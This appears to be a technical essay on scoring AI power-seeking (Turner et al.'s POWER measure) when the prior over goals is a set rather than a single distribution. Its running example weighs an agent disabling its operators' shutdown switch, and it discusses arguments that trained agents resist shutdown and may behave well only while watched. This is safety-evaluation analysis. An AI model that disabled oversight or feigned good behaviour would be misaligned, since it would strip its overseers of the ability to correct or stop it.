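# Scoring how much power an action seeks when the prior over goals is a set: lower and upper power, and the rules for comparing them

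## The power score and its dependence on the goal prior

In artificial intelligence research, power-seeking means behaviour that puts an agent in a better position to get what it wants, whatever that is. Concern about it comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, best known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same few things useful for reaching them, such as staying switched on and keeping their options open. Telling whether an action seeks power requires a measure of power. A leading proposal is to average how well the agent could achieve each goal it might have from its current position, giving more weight to likelier goals.

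The weights form a probability distribution over goals, called the goal prior, and two people with different priors can disagree about which of two actions gains an agent more power. For an agent whose goals we cannot inspect, nobody knows the right prior. One response is to work with a set of priors, so that each action has a lowest and a highest power score across the set. The theory of imprecise probability, which studies beliefs too indefinite for a single probability, offers several rules for comparing options scored this way, and these rules sometimes give different answers. Nobody seems to have published a power measure of exactly this kind, so we have to derive its behaviour from that of its parts.

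### The formula

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start with such a process but leave out the rewards, so that the world stays fixed while the goal varies. A goal is then a reward function R that gives each state a number, here between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A reward n steps away has weight γⁿ, where the discount rate γ is also between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ near 1 is far-sighted.

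The value of a policy from a state s is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, and the optimal value V∗(s) is the most that any policy can achieve for the goal in question. We could average V∗(s) over the goal prior and stop there. But that average credits the agent with R(s), the reward for being where it already is, over which it no longer has any control. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The score of Turner and colleagues, which they write POWER, repairs both defects:

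POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

Here E is the expectation over goals drawn from the goal prior. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards from the next step onwards. Their weights add to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front is the reciprocal of that sum. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the future rewards the agent would collect if it acted optimally for whichever goal it had. So it too lies between 0 and 1.

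The agent knows its goal and optimises for it. The score averages over goals only after this optimisation, because the evaluator does not know which goal the agent has.

The power score assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, which is a strong idealisation. One policy is to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues raise this case, and in an appendix they replace the optimal policy with the best one that the agent knows about. The goal prior enters both versions in the same way, so the simpler version is enough here.

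Their definition of power-seeking compares two actions at a given state. Action a seeks more power than action a′ when the expected POWER of the state that a leads to is at least as great as the expected POWER of the state that a′ leads to. The inequality is weak, so when two actions have equal scores, each counts as seeking more power than the other.

### Some published values

For a small example world, Turner and colleagues draw the reward of every state independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. A dead end then has POWER 1/2, because the agent stays there forever and collects the same reward at each step, which averages 1/2 over the draws. If the agent can either stay in its current state for good or move to a neighbouring state and stay there for good, the current state has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. (Both draws fall below x with probability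 x², so the larger one has density 2x and mean 2/3.) Both values hold at every discount rate. If the agent cannot remain in the neighbouring state and must return after each visit, it can collect that state's reward only every other step, and the current state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as the agent becomes more far-sighted, with γ rising from 0 towards 1.

All this fits the idea that more choice means more power, but it doesn't imply that agents will usually choose actions that lead to more power. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

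The values also depend on the uniform prior. If all the probability is on the single goal that gives reward 1 in the dead end and 0 elsewhere, the dead end has POWER 1, the highest possible score. The state with two permanent outcomes scores 0, because no path leads from it to the dead end. Turner and colleagues make this point about the dead end and respond by counting how many rearrangements of a prior favour each state, but that method has its own difficulties.

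### A running example

Suppose an agent's operators can shut it down with a switch. The agent eventually reaches one of four outcomes, "off", a, b or c, and stays there. In "off" it no longer runs. In a it carries on with the task the operators gave it, and in b and c it carries on with projects they would stop. Each possible goal gives reward 1 in exactly one of the four outcomes and 0 everywhere else. The agent is as far-sighted as possible, so we take the limit as γ approaches 1.

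If the agent needs n steps to reach the outcome it wants, its score for that goal is γ to the power n − 1, which tends to 1 as γ does. If it cannot reach the outcome, its score is 0. Averaging these limiting scores over the goal prior gives the probability that the agent can still get what it wants. A state's option set is the set of long-run outcomes the agent can still bring about from that state. In the limit, the state's power score is the prior probability of its option set.

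We lose little by going to the limit. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous in γ, so any strict ordering in the limit also holds for agents who are far-sighted enough. They also prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction and with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ (for rewards between 0 and 1). In the limit, therefore, only steps that the agent cannot reverse can change its POWER, whatever the goal prior.

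Let "off" have prior probability t, and let a, b and c have (1 − t)/3 each. The agent has four actions. *Shut down* leads straight to "off". *Disable the switch* rules out "off" and leaves a, b and c. *Keep the switch* leaves "off" and a, since the operators would intervene before the agent reached b or c. With *Coin flip*, the agent shuts down on heads and disables the switch on tails.

| Action | Outcomes still open | Power score | t = 1/4 | t = 0.7 |
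|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | off | t | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Disable the switch | a, b, c | 1 − t | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Keep the switch | off, a | 1/3 + 2t/3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Coin flip | off on heads; a, b, c on tails | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The definition averages over the states an action may lead to, so Coin flip scores half of t plus half of 1 − t, which is 1/2 for every t.

At t = 1/4 the four outcomes are equally likely, and disabling the switch scores three times as much as shutting down, as most people would expect. The two actions score equally at t = 1/2, and at t = 0.7 shutting down scores higher. Disabling the switch would still score highest if the all-or-nothing goals were replaced with independent uniform rewards. Shut down, Keep the switch and Disable the switch would then score 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, the average highest reward in one, two and three draws, and Coin flip would score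 5/8.

At t = 0.7, the agent gains power by turning itself off. This may seem absurd, but it follows because POWER measures the ability to get what one wants, and this agent probably wants to be off. Someone who understands power as control over other people has some reason to be dissatisfied with this definition. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent with any goal at all can seek power in this sense, even one that selflessly wants to benefit humanity or save the whales. The objection seems to be a fair reason not to infer danger from a high score, but it doesn't give us a better prior.

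### Is an even prior the safe default?

There are two reasons not to treat t = 1/4 as the neutral choice and t = 0.7 as contrived. The simpler one is that we usually know something about how an agent came to have its goals. Designers try to specify good reward functions, as Turner and colleagues grant, and designers who want an agent to accept shutdown will try to shift its goals in that direction. They may fail, and the evaluator does not know how often.

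The other reason, which is unrelated to training, is that an even prior depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move about freely but which it can never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the reasoning that made shutdown look unattractive for most goals now makes Dreamland look attractive for most goals. Similarly, if we split "off" in the running example into seven such states, all open to an agent that shuts down, and spread the prior evenly over the resulting ten outcomes, the probability of "off" rises from t = 1/4 to t = 7/10.

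Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for those who argue from the number of outcomes to how agents are likely to behave. Either most agents would enter Dreamland, so the threat is easy to remove, or a sophisticated agent would value the states of Dreamland about equally, so counting outcomes was never a good guide. The second answer seems more sensible, but it is a claim about which goals are likely, and anyone who gives it is no longer deriving the prior from the list of states.

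We also cannot avoid the dependence on how we list the goals by choosing a measure that does not mention a prior. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a score for a person's power, based on their ability to attain each of a range of possible goals. One of its axioms, neutrality, makes the score depend only on how many goals the person can attain and how well, not on which goals they are. Someone who can choose among k goals, each with certainty, has a power of log₂ k. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which attributes a measure of this form to Heitzig and Potham, gives it a Bayesian reading with a uniform prior over goals, so neutrality between goals is a prior too. In the running example, Disable the switch scores log₂ 3, about 1.58, and Shut down scores 0. Once we split "off"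 into seven goals, Shut down scores log₂ 7, about 2.81.

### From one prior to a set

Turner (2022), in his doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a state's POWER under two priors differs by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Between the priors with t = 1/4 and t = 0.7, this distance is 0.45, and the score of Shut down changes by exactly that amount.

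Two actions are compared by their power difference, the score of one minus the score of the other under the same goal prior. Since the two scores can move in opposite directions, the power difference can change by up to twice the distance between the priors. For Shut down minus Disable the switch, it changes by 0.9, from −0.5 to 0.4, as t rises from 1/4 to 0.7. A lead of size m therefore survives any change to a prior less than m/2 away. This bound is exact in the example, where a lead of 0.5 at t = 1/4 lasts until t has risen by 0.25. Strict verdicts thus survive small changes of prior, which gives some reassurance to an evaluator whose prior is roughly right but doesn't help one who cannot decide between t = 1/4 and t = 0.7.

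Such an evaluator might mix the two priors. Turner shows that this mixes the power scores in the same proportions. If the prior with t = 0.7 gets weight w and the prior with t = 1/4 gets the rest, the mixture has t = 0.25 + 0.45w, and Shut down scores higher than Disable the switch once w exceeds 5/9. The ranking therefore depends on w, which is also unknown.

The alternative is to keep both priors. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent a state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of it as a committee in which each member has precise opinions and the committee as a whole represents yours. A set of goal priors is a credal set about the agent's goal. It contains every goal prior that the evaluator does not rule out. Which ones to rule out is a separate problem.

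Each member of such a committee calculates an expected value for an uncertain quantity. The smallest is the lower expectation and the largest is the upper expectation. (If an infinite set has no smallest or largest value, the limit that the values approach takes its place.) When the quantity is how well the agent could do by its goal, these are called lower power and upper power. With a committee of two members, one at t = 1/4 and one at t = 0.7, Shut down has lower power 0.25 and upper power 0.7, Disable the switch has 0.3 and 0.75, and Keep the switch has 0.5 and 0.8. For Coin flip both are 0.5, because the members' disagreement about the goal does not affect its score.

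The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that summaries of this kind leave information out. Its example is an urn with thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing blue lies anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of drawing yellow, but the two intervals don't show that these probabilities always add up to 2/3. The intervals for Shut down and Disable the switch have the same defect. The two scores add up to 1 under every prior in the example, so the prior that gives Shut down its lowest score gives Disable the switch its highest. One prior puts Disable the switch ahead by 0.5, and the other puts Shut down ahead by 0.4. But the intervals overlap almost entirely, so someone who saw only the four endpoints might conclude that the two actions are about equal, with Disable the switch slightly ahead.

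## Choosing the set of goal priors

The two-member committee, with one prior at t = 1/4 and the other at t = 0.7, was a convenient example, but it doesn't summarize what we know about an agent's goals. There are several more principled ways to build a set of goal priors. They differ in what they assume, and if we assume very little, we usually can't conclude much.

### Lists and mixtures

An evaluator could ask several experts for their goal priors and keep them all. This records how the experts disagree but does not protect against a mistake they share. In our committee, both members think b and c together are twice as likely as a. They agree only because we split the remaining probability evenly in both priors, so their agreement is not evidence about real agents.

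We then have to decide whether to add all mixtures of the priors on the list, which would give us the list's convex hull. The power score under a mixture is the average of the scores under the listed priors, weighted as in the mixture, so it lies between the lowest and highest of those scores. Lower power, upper power and the extremes of any power difference are therefore the same for the list and its hull. The hull matters only when we look for the best of several actions, because an action can score highest under a mixture even if it doesn't score highest under any prior on the list.

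In imprecise probability, convex sets are the usual choice. De Cooman and Miranda (2008) explain in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* that a convex set that includes its boundary contains exactly the same information as the lower expectations of all bounded quantities. But a convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a mixture can lose a property that every expert agrees on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which two experts agree that two events are independent, but one gives each event probability 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. An even mixture gives each event probability 1/2 but gives both together 5/18 instead of 1/4, so the events are no longer independent. If each event is that a different state carries a reward, an evaluator who is sure that rewards are independent should reject the mixture. Lower and upper power are the same whether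 or not the set includes the mixture.

### Contamination sets

A contamination set, a device from robust statistics, starts from one central prior P and a number ε between 0 and 1. It contains every prior of the form (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q may be any goal prior. We can read ε as the probability that the evaluator's account of how the agent got its goal is wrong, in some way that nobody knows how to model.

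Suppose an action scores p under the central prior. Its score under a member of the set is (1 − ε)p plus ε times its score under Q. The least favourable Q is certain of a goal for which the action is useless, and contributes 0. The most favourable Q is certain of a goal that the action allows the agent to achieve in full, and contributes ε. So:

lower power = (1 − ε)p

upper power = (1 − ε)p + ε

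The interval has width ε for every p. With t = 1/4 at the centre and ε = 0.2, Shut down scores from 0.2 to 0.4, Keep the switch from 0.4 to 0.6, and Disable the switch from 0.6 to 0.8. Coin flip is an exception and stays at 1/2 because it scores the same for all four goals. If we also allowed one goal with reward 0 everywhere and another with reward 1 everywhere, Coin flip would score from 0.4 to 0.6.

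The central score is not usually in the middle of the interval. Disabling the switch has a central score of 0.75, which can fall by 0.15 but rise by only 0.05. Contamination removes at most a fraction ε of any goal's probability, so the probability of "off" can rise from 0.25 to 0.4 but can fall only to 0.2. If the set instead contained every prior within total variation distance 0.2 of the centre, the probability of "off" could range from 0.05 to 0.45. An evaluator who fears that the central prior badly overrates some goal should therefore not choose a contamination set with a small ε.

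Contamination sets are easy to define and calculate with, and we can work out how much contamination we can allow before a verdict changes. But each set is built around a particular prior, and any reason to distrust the even prior is also a reason to distrust a narrow contamination set around it.

### The set of all priors

When ε = 1, the set contains every goal prior, whatever its centre. Every state then has lower power 0 and upper power 1, because one prior puts all its probability on the goal whose rewards are all 0, and another puts all of it on the goal whose rewards are all 1. Excluding these two odd goals wouldn't help much. In the running example, Shut down would still score 1 if the agent certainly wants "off" and 0 if it certainly wants a.

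The set of all priors has some merit as a model of complete ignorance. The POWER of a dead end rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if the prior is uniform over the square of its reward instead of over the reward itself. An ignorant person has no reason to prefer either description, and the set contains both priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Chandler's general argument of this kind, about suspending judgement on a quantity and on its inverse.

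A theorem of de Cooman and Miranda shows that if a convex set of priors stays within itself under every transformation of the outcomes, including those that merge several outcomes into one, it must contain every prior. One such transformation sends every outcome to "off", which turns any prior into certainty of "off", so the set must contain that certainty. The same argument applies to every other outcome, and mixing these certainties gives all the priors there are.

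With a set this wide, we can hardly learn anything. Suppose we observe something nine times as likely if the agent wants "off" as if it doesn't. A prior that gave "off" probability 0.1 now gives it 0.5, but a prior that gave it 0.01 now gives it only about 0.08. For any final probability between 0 and 1, some prior in the set leads to it, so the interval still runs from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. It quotes Peter Walley, a leading theorist of imprecise probability, who accepts the result as appropriate for complete ignorance but doesn't expect such a model to be much use in practice.

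Some comparisons between actions do survive. If one action does at least as well as another for every goal, it does at least as well on average under every prior. If it does worse for even one goal, it does worse under at least one prior, because the set includes a prior certain of that goal. Keep the switch does at least as well as Shut down for every goal, because it leaves "off" open and adds outcome a. It is strictly better for an agent that wants a and equally good for the rest. Disable the switch fails the same comparison with Shut down, because an agent that wants "off" does worse.

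*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) develops this idea for agents that choose between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If the lotteries available in one situation include all those available in a second, any agent that maximises expected utility does at least as well in the first. If the first set also extends beyond the second in every direction, the agent does strictly better unless it is indifferent between all outcomes, because it can always shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

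Tarsney suggests that survival usually beats destruction in this sense, since an agent that survives could get roughly the same results as destruction by doing nothing. This holds only if the surviving agent still has a way to get those results. In our running example, Disable the switch would do at least as well as Shut down for every goal if the agent could disable the operators' switch and keep one of its own, but it can't. Tarsney also grants that most choices involve trade-offs, so one option will rarely include everything that another offers.

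### Two kinds of symmetry

If we want more verdicts than the set of all priors gives, without favouring any outcome, we might require that the outcomes be treated alike. There are two very different ways to do this.

de Cooman and Miranda explain the difference with a coin. Suppose you know nothing about it, and it may even have two heads. Your beliefs should then not change if we swap the labels "heads" and "tails". The same is true if you know that the coin and the toss are perfectly symmetrical. Yet only in that case do you have a reason to think heads and tails equally likely. A single probability has to be 1/2 both times, so it can't express the difference. A set can. Someone who is ignorant may include a probability of 0.9 for heads, so long as 0.1 is in the set as well. Someone who knows that the coin is fair includes only 1/2.

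Relabelling any prior in the ignorant person's set gives another prior in the set. De Cooman and Miranda call this property weak invariance. They call a set strongly invariant if relabelling leaves every prior in it unchanged. We call a prior *symmetric* if no relabelling changes it, so a strongly invariant set contains only symmetric priors.

In the running example, the prior at t = 0.7 gives 0.7 to one outcome and 0.1 to each of the other three. Adding its relabelled copies produces a set closed under relabelling, with four priors that each favour a different outcome.

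| Action | "off" has 0.7 | a has 0.7 | b has 0.7 | c has 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Keep the switch | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Disable the switch | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Lower and upper power are 0.1 and 0.7 for Shut down, 0.2 and 0.8 for Keep the switch, and 0.3 and 0.9 for Disable the switch. Both rise with the number of outcomes left open. More generally, if a set of priors is closed under relabelling and one option set contains a relabelled copy of a second, the first has lower and upper power at least as high as the second. The priors still disagree on the order, though, and one of them puts Shut down 0.4 ahead of Disable the switch.

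The rearrangements of a prior that Turner and colleagues count form a set of this kind, which they call an orbit. The count works like a vote, and here Disable the switch beats Shut down by three votes to one. They prove that a state never loses such a vote to another state if its options contain a relabelled copy of the other's. But they point out that some members of an orbit may be more likely to arise in practice than others, which a vote ignores.

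No vote is needed when the priors are symmetric. Extra options never reduce the value of the best option, and a symmetric prior gives an option set and its relabelled copy the same score. So a state whose option set contains a relabelled copy of another state's has at least as much power under every symmetric prior. If each goal has just one good outcome, the only symmetric prior in the running example is the even one, which gives t = 1/4 again. There are more symmetric priors if goals can have several good outcomes. For example, a goal might give reward 1 in exactly k of the four outcomes, with every choice of k outcomes equally likely.

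| Action | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Keep the switch | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Disable the switch | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |

Keep the switch scores higher than Shut down under all three priors, even though their intervals overlap. The interval for Shut down runs from 1/4 to 3/4, and the interval for Keep the switch runs from 1/2 to 1.

A set of symmetric priors gives much more informative results than a set that is merely closed under relabelling, so it matters whether we can justify assuming symmetry. Tarsney looks for results that hold under every symmetric prior that gives positive probability to every region of possible goals with positive volume and makes it almost certain that the agent cares about something. Tarsney defends symmetry as a way to express ignorance of the agent's final goals. But if de Cooman and Miranda are right about the coin, ignorance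 justifies only a set closed under relabelling. I think they are right, and that results about symmetric priors apply to agents whose origins really favour no outcome over any other, and a trained agent is unlikely to be one.

Which priors count as symmetric also depends on how we list the outcomes. If we split "off" into seven states, as in Thorstad's Dreamland, the outcomes available after Shut down include a relabelled copy of the three available after disabling the switch. Every symmetric prior over the ten outcomes then gives Shut down at least as much power as disabling the switch, so replacing one even prior with the set of all symmetric priors does not prevent this reversal.

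### The scale of rewards

So far we have added values across goals as though a reward of 1 meant the same for each goal. The agent's behavior can't confirm this, because multiplying all of a goal's rewards by the same positive constant leaves the same policies optimal. But this rescaling changes how much the goal counts in the power score. At t = 0.7, giving the goal of being off a reward of 0.1 instead of 1 cuts the score of Shut down from 0.7 to 0.07, which puts Disable the switch far ahead.

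Let p(g) be the probability of goal g, k(g) its unknown constant, and d(g) how much better action A does than action B for that goal before scaling by k(g). The power difference is the sum of p(g) × k(g) × d(g) over all goals. If one possible goal favours A and another favours B, we can give the sum either sign by choosing a large constant for one of them and small constants for the rest. A comparison therefore holds whatever the constants are only if it holds for every possible goal separately.

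This is the test that we met with the set of all priors, and for the same reason. Only the products p(g) × k(g) matter to the comparison, and if we divide them by their total they form another goal prior. An evaluator who knows the goal prior perfectly but has no idea of the scales is therefore no better placed to compare two actions than one who knows only which goals are possible. (The result about symmetric priors survives if relabelled copies of the same goal always have the same constant, since the products are then symmetric too.)

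We could set the scale by convention. One convention gives each goal's worst outcome reward 0 and its best outcome reward 1. Another makes each goal's rewards add up to 1, so a goal with three good outcomes gets 1/3 for each and counts a third as much as it does under the first convention. We can calculate with either, but no fact about the agent determines which to use.

Another response is to measure the probability that an action is optimal instead of how well the agent does. Turner and colleagues define it as the prior probability of the goals for which some optimal policy takes that action. Multiplying a goal's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change this probability. As with power, a set of priors gives it a lower and an upper value.

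In the running example, the probability of being optimal equals the power score for Shut down, Keep the switch and Disable the switch, because each of these actions gives the agent either everything it wants or nothing. Coin flip has a power score of 1/2 but probability 0 of being optimal, because every agent gets what it wants half the time with Coin flip and has a better action available. If Shut down were the only alternative, Coin flip would be optimal with probability 1 − t. The probability of being optimal therefore depends on what else the agent could do, unlike the power score.

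It also ignores how much an agent gains, as a case from Tarsney shows. An agent can go up and get a lottery over outcomes x, y and z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Or it can go down and choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more, since swapping x and y turns the up lottery into one of the two down lotteries. But both down lotteries are better than the up lottery if the agent prefers y to x, and both are worse if it prefers x to y. So under any symmetric prior where ties have probability zero, each direction is optimal with probability 1/2. The average value of the best available lottery does show the difference. With independent uniform rewards, it is 1/2 for going up and 19/36 for going down.

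The probability that an action is optimal is better suited to predicting what an agent will do than to measuring what it could do, but even the prediction depends on the prior. If the set contains all priors, this probability ranges from 0 to 1 for any action that is optimal for some goals and not for others.

### Evidence from training

Facts about how an agent acquired its goal can narrow the set. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goals as the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour in training was consistent with both wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and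 ran to the end.

Training does not determine the rewards of unvisited states, so rearranging those rewards gives a goal that is still compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar use this to argue that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Suppose the agent can shut down, which gives a reward once, or go to any of n states that it can revisit for ever. If shutting down is optimal under a compatible goal, swapping the shutdown reward with that of one of the n states makes a sufficiently far-sighted agent prefer to stay on. The n possible swaps give n different goals, so at least n goals favour staying on for each goal that favours shutting down. If training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1), which is 3/4 when n = 3.

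The equal chances matter a lot here. The training data support only a set of goals closed under relabelling of the unvisited states, and the random draw turns this set into a symmetric prior over those states. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among their simplifying assumptions, along with the assumption that the agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. If we instead keep every prior over the compatible goals, the power of a state that leads only to unvisited states still ranges from 0 to 1.

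Good behaviour in training may rule out fewer goals than we would like, even among goals for familiar outcomes. Suppose that in our running example b and c were out of reach during training, and the agent always chose "off" over a. This rules out the goal of reaching a, but not the goals of reaching b or c, because an agent that wants b or c loses nothing by shutting down when it can reach neither. The probability of "off" can still be anything from 0 to 1. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a more troubling possibility, in which a policy with bad goals behaves well while it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Training would then reinforce the bad goals along with the good behaviour.

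Thorstad is more optimistic. Some agents do learn the wrong goal. One learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But many of the examples involve very simple systems, and Thorstad argues that such errors become rarer and smaller as systems grow more capable and meet a wider range of environments. This seems a good reason to doubt Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that new situations will be cut off from everything in training. Thorstad also asked a language model, GPT-4o, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. That is weaker evidence, since a model that can predict what people want to hear could give the same answer whatever its goal.

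Our beliefs about training affect the verdict mainly through the prior we put at the centre of the set. Suppose we think the designers probably succeeded, and our central prior gives probability 1/2 to the agent wanting to do its task and 1/2 to it wanting to be off. With ε = 0.1, the score for Keep the switch ranges from 0.9 to 1, while the scores for Shut down and Disable the switch both range from 0.45 to 0.55. If we put the even prior at the centre instead, the score for Disable the switch ranges from 0.675 to 0.775, and the score for Keep the switch from 0.45 to 0.55. An evaluator who finds both accounts of training credible should include the priors from both sets.

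### Is the set as arbitrary as a prior?

One objection is that using a set of priors only moves the problem. We refused to choose t = 1/4 because nothing justified that exact number, but now we have to choose ε = 0.1 rather than 0.11. If we can't justify a single prior, it isn't clear how we can justify a set with exact boundaries. Perhaps we need a set of sets, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this regress and cites Jon Williamson, who concludes that we should stop at a single probability.

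The encyclopedia's pragmatic reply is that a model should be as complicated as its purpose requires. For example, a model of the tides must include the moon, but a model of a cannonball's path need not, and both can leave out Venus. A set of priors is worth the added complexity because, unlike a single prior, it can distinguish ignorance from knowledge of symmetry. Assigning probabilities to the members of the set and averaging would produce a single prior again.

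This explains why we might stop at sets, but not why we should choose one set over another. Adding priors to a set can only widen intervals and remove unanimous verdicts. It cannot reverse a strict unanimous verdict, as exchanging one prior for another can. An evaluator who is unsure whether a prior belongs in the set can therefore include it, at the risk of learning less. Leaving out a prior that belongs is more dangerous, because the remaining priors may then all give the same false verdict.

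I think the objection is right about the exact edge of the set, but this matters little when a verdict stays the same even after we widen the set considerably. The objection is stronger against the choice of centre, especially when that choice depends on how we describe the outcomes. For example, a contamination set around the even prior over four outcomes needs an ε of at least 0.6 to include the prior we got by splitting "off" into seven, and at ε = 0.6 the lower and upper power of every state already differ by 0.6.

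## Computing lower and upper power

Suppose the evaluator has chosen a set of goal priors. In the running example, let the probability t of "off" range from 0.1 to 0.7, with the rest still split evenly among a, b and c. This set contains the even prior, the prior that made shutting down look powerful, and everything in between. Although the set is infinite, we solve the agent's planning problem only once for each goal and then take averages.

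### One payoff for each goal

Given a goal g and an action, we compute the optimal value V∗(s′) for each state s′ that the action may lead to, subtract the reward R(s′), and multiply the difference by (1 − γ)/γ, as in the formula for POWER. Any standard planning algorithm can compute V∗ because the goal is fixed. We then average the results over the states s′, using the transition probabilities. This average is the action's payoff u(g), which measures how well an agent with goal g could do after taking the action.

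If p(g) is the prior probability of goal g, the action's power score is the sum of p(g) × u(g) over all goals. The payoffs u(g) don't depend on the prior, so the score is linear in it. The table gives the payoffs in the running example and the scores at the two ends of the range.

| Action | Wants "off" | Wants a | Wants b | Wants c | Score at t = 0.1 | Score at t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
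| Shut down | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Disable the switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Keep the switch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Coin flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each score is linear in t, so its minimum and maximum are at the ends of t's range. Lower and upper power are 0.1 and 0.7 for Shut down, 0.3 and 0.9 for Disable the switch, and 0.4 and 0.8 for Keep the switch. Coin flip scores 0.5 for every t.

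### Corners and linear programmes

The same reasoning works for larger sets. A set defined by linear constraints is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and a linear function on a polytope takes its smallest and largest values at corners. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, uses a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. The lower expectation of any bet on the coin is the smaller of its expected values at those two probabilities. A bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails has expected values of 2.28 and 2.7, so its lower expectation is 2.28.

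Now suppose that the evaluator still puts t between 0.1 and 0.7 but no longer insists on an even split among a, b and c. This set has six corners, each with t at 0.1 or 0.7 and all the remaining probability on one of the other three outcomes. The intervals for Shut down, Disable the switch and Coin flip stay the same, since each of these actions has the same payoff for a, b and c. The interval for Keep the switch grows from 0.4–0.8 to 0.1–1. The even split, which we had no good reason to assume, had made that interval less than half as wide.

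There can be far too many corners to check. If there are twenty goals and none may have a probability above 0.1, each corner gives 0.1 to ten of the goals and nothing to the others, which makes 184,756 corners. In this case there is a shortcut, because lower power is just the average of the ten lowest payoffs. In general we can use linear programming, which finds the extremes of a linear function under linear constraints without listing the corners. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and Interval Dominance*, write out the programme. With goals in the place of their outcomes, it is:

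minimise the sum of p(g) × u(g)

subject to: every p(g) is at least 0, the p(g) add up to 1, and the expectation of each quantity fᵢ under p is at least bᵢ

The quantities fᵢ and the bounds bᵢ describe what the evaluator believes about the goal. Maximising instead of minimising gives upper power.

Each such programme has a dual, a second programme with the same optimal value. The dual finds the largest number α such that α plus some non-negative multiples of the differences fᵢ(g) − bᵢ is at most u(g) for every goal g. Every prior in the set gives these differences an expectation of at least 0, so every prior gives the action a score of at least α. A solution to the dual is therefore a short, checkable proof of this lower bound. For Disable the switch, the payoff equals 0.3 + (0.7 − x), where x is 1 if the agent wants "off" and 0 otherwise. The expectation of x is t, which is at most 0.7,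 so the score is at least 0.3.

A score that is linear in the prior need not be linear in the parameter that describes the prior. Suppose that each of the four outcomes independently has reward 1 with probability q and reward 0 otherwise, where q can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Shut down scores q and Disable the switch scores 1 − (1 − q)³. Checking only the ends of the range would suggest that Disable the switch leads by between 0.099 and 0.171, but at q = 0.5 it leads by 0.375. The priors in this set lie on a curve because independence is not a linear constraint, and Nakharutai and colleagues exclude such constraints from their method for the same reason.

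### Continuous goals

When rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many goals, so we cannot solve a planning problem for each. Instead, we can draw a random sample of goals and average their payoffs. This works well with a single prior, because the average is right in expectation however small the sample.

Drawing a separate sample of goals for each of several priors and taking the smallest average is a bad way to estimate lower power, as Decadt, de Cooman and De Bock (2019) explain in *Monte Carlo Estimation for Imprecise Probabilities*. The smallest of several noisy averages tends to be one that came out too low by chance. Suppose an action's true score is 0.5 under every prior in the set, its payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we sample 100 goals for each prior. The expected value of the smallest average is about 0.456 with ten priors and about 0.43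 with a hundred, so adding priors to cover the set better makes the estimate worse. Estimates of upper power tend to be too high for the same reason, and the interval between the two comes out too wide.

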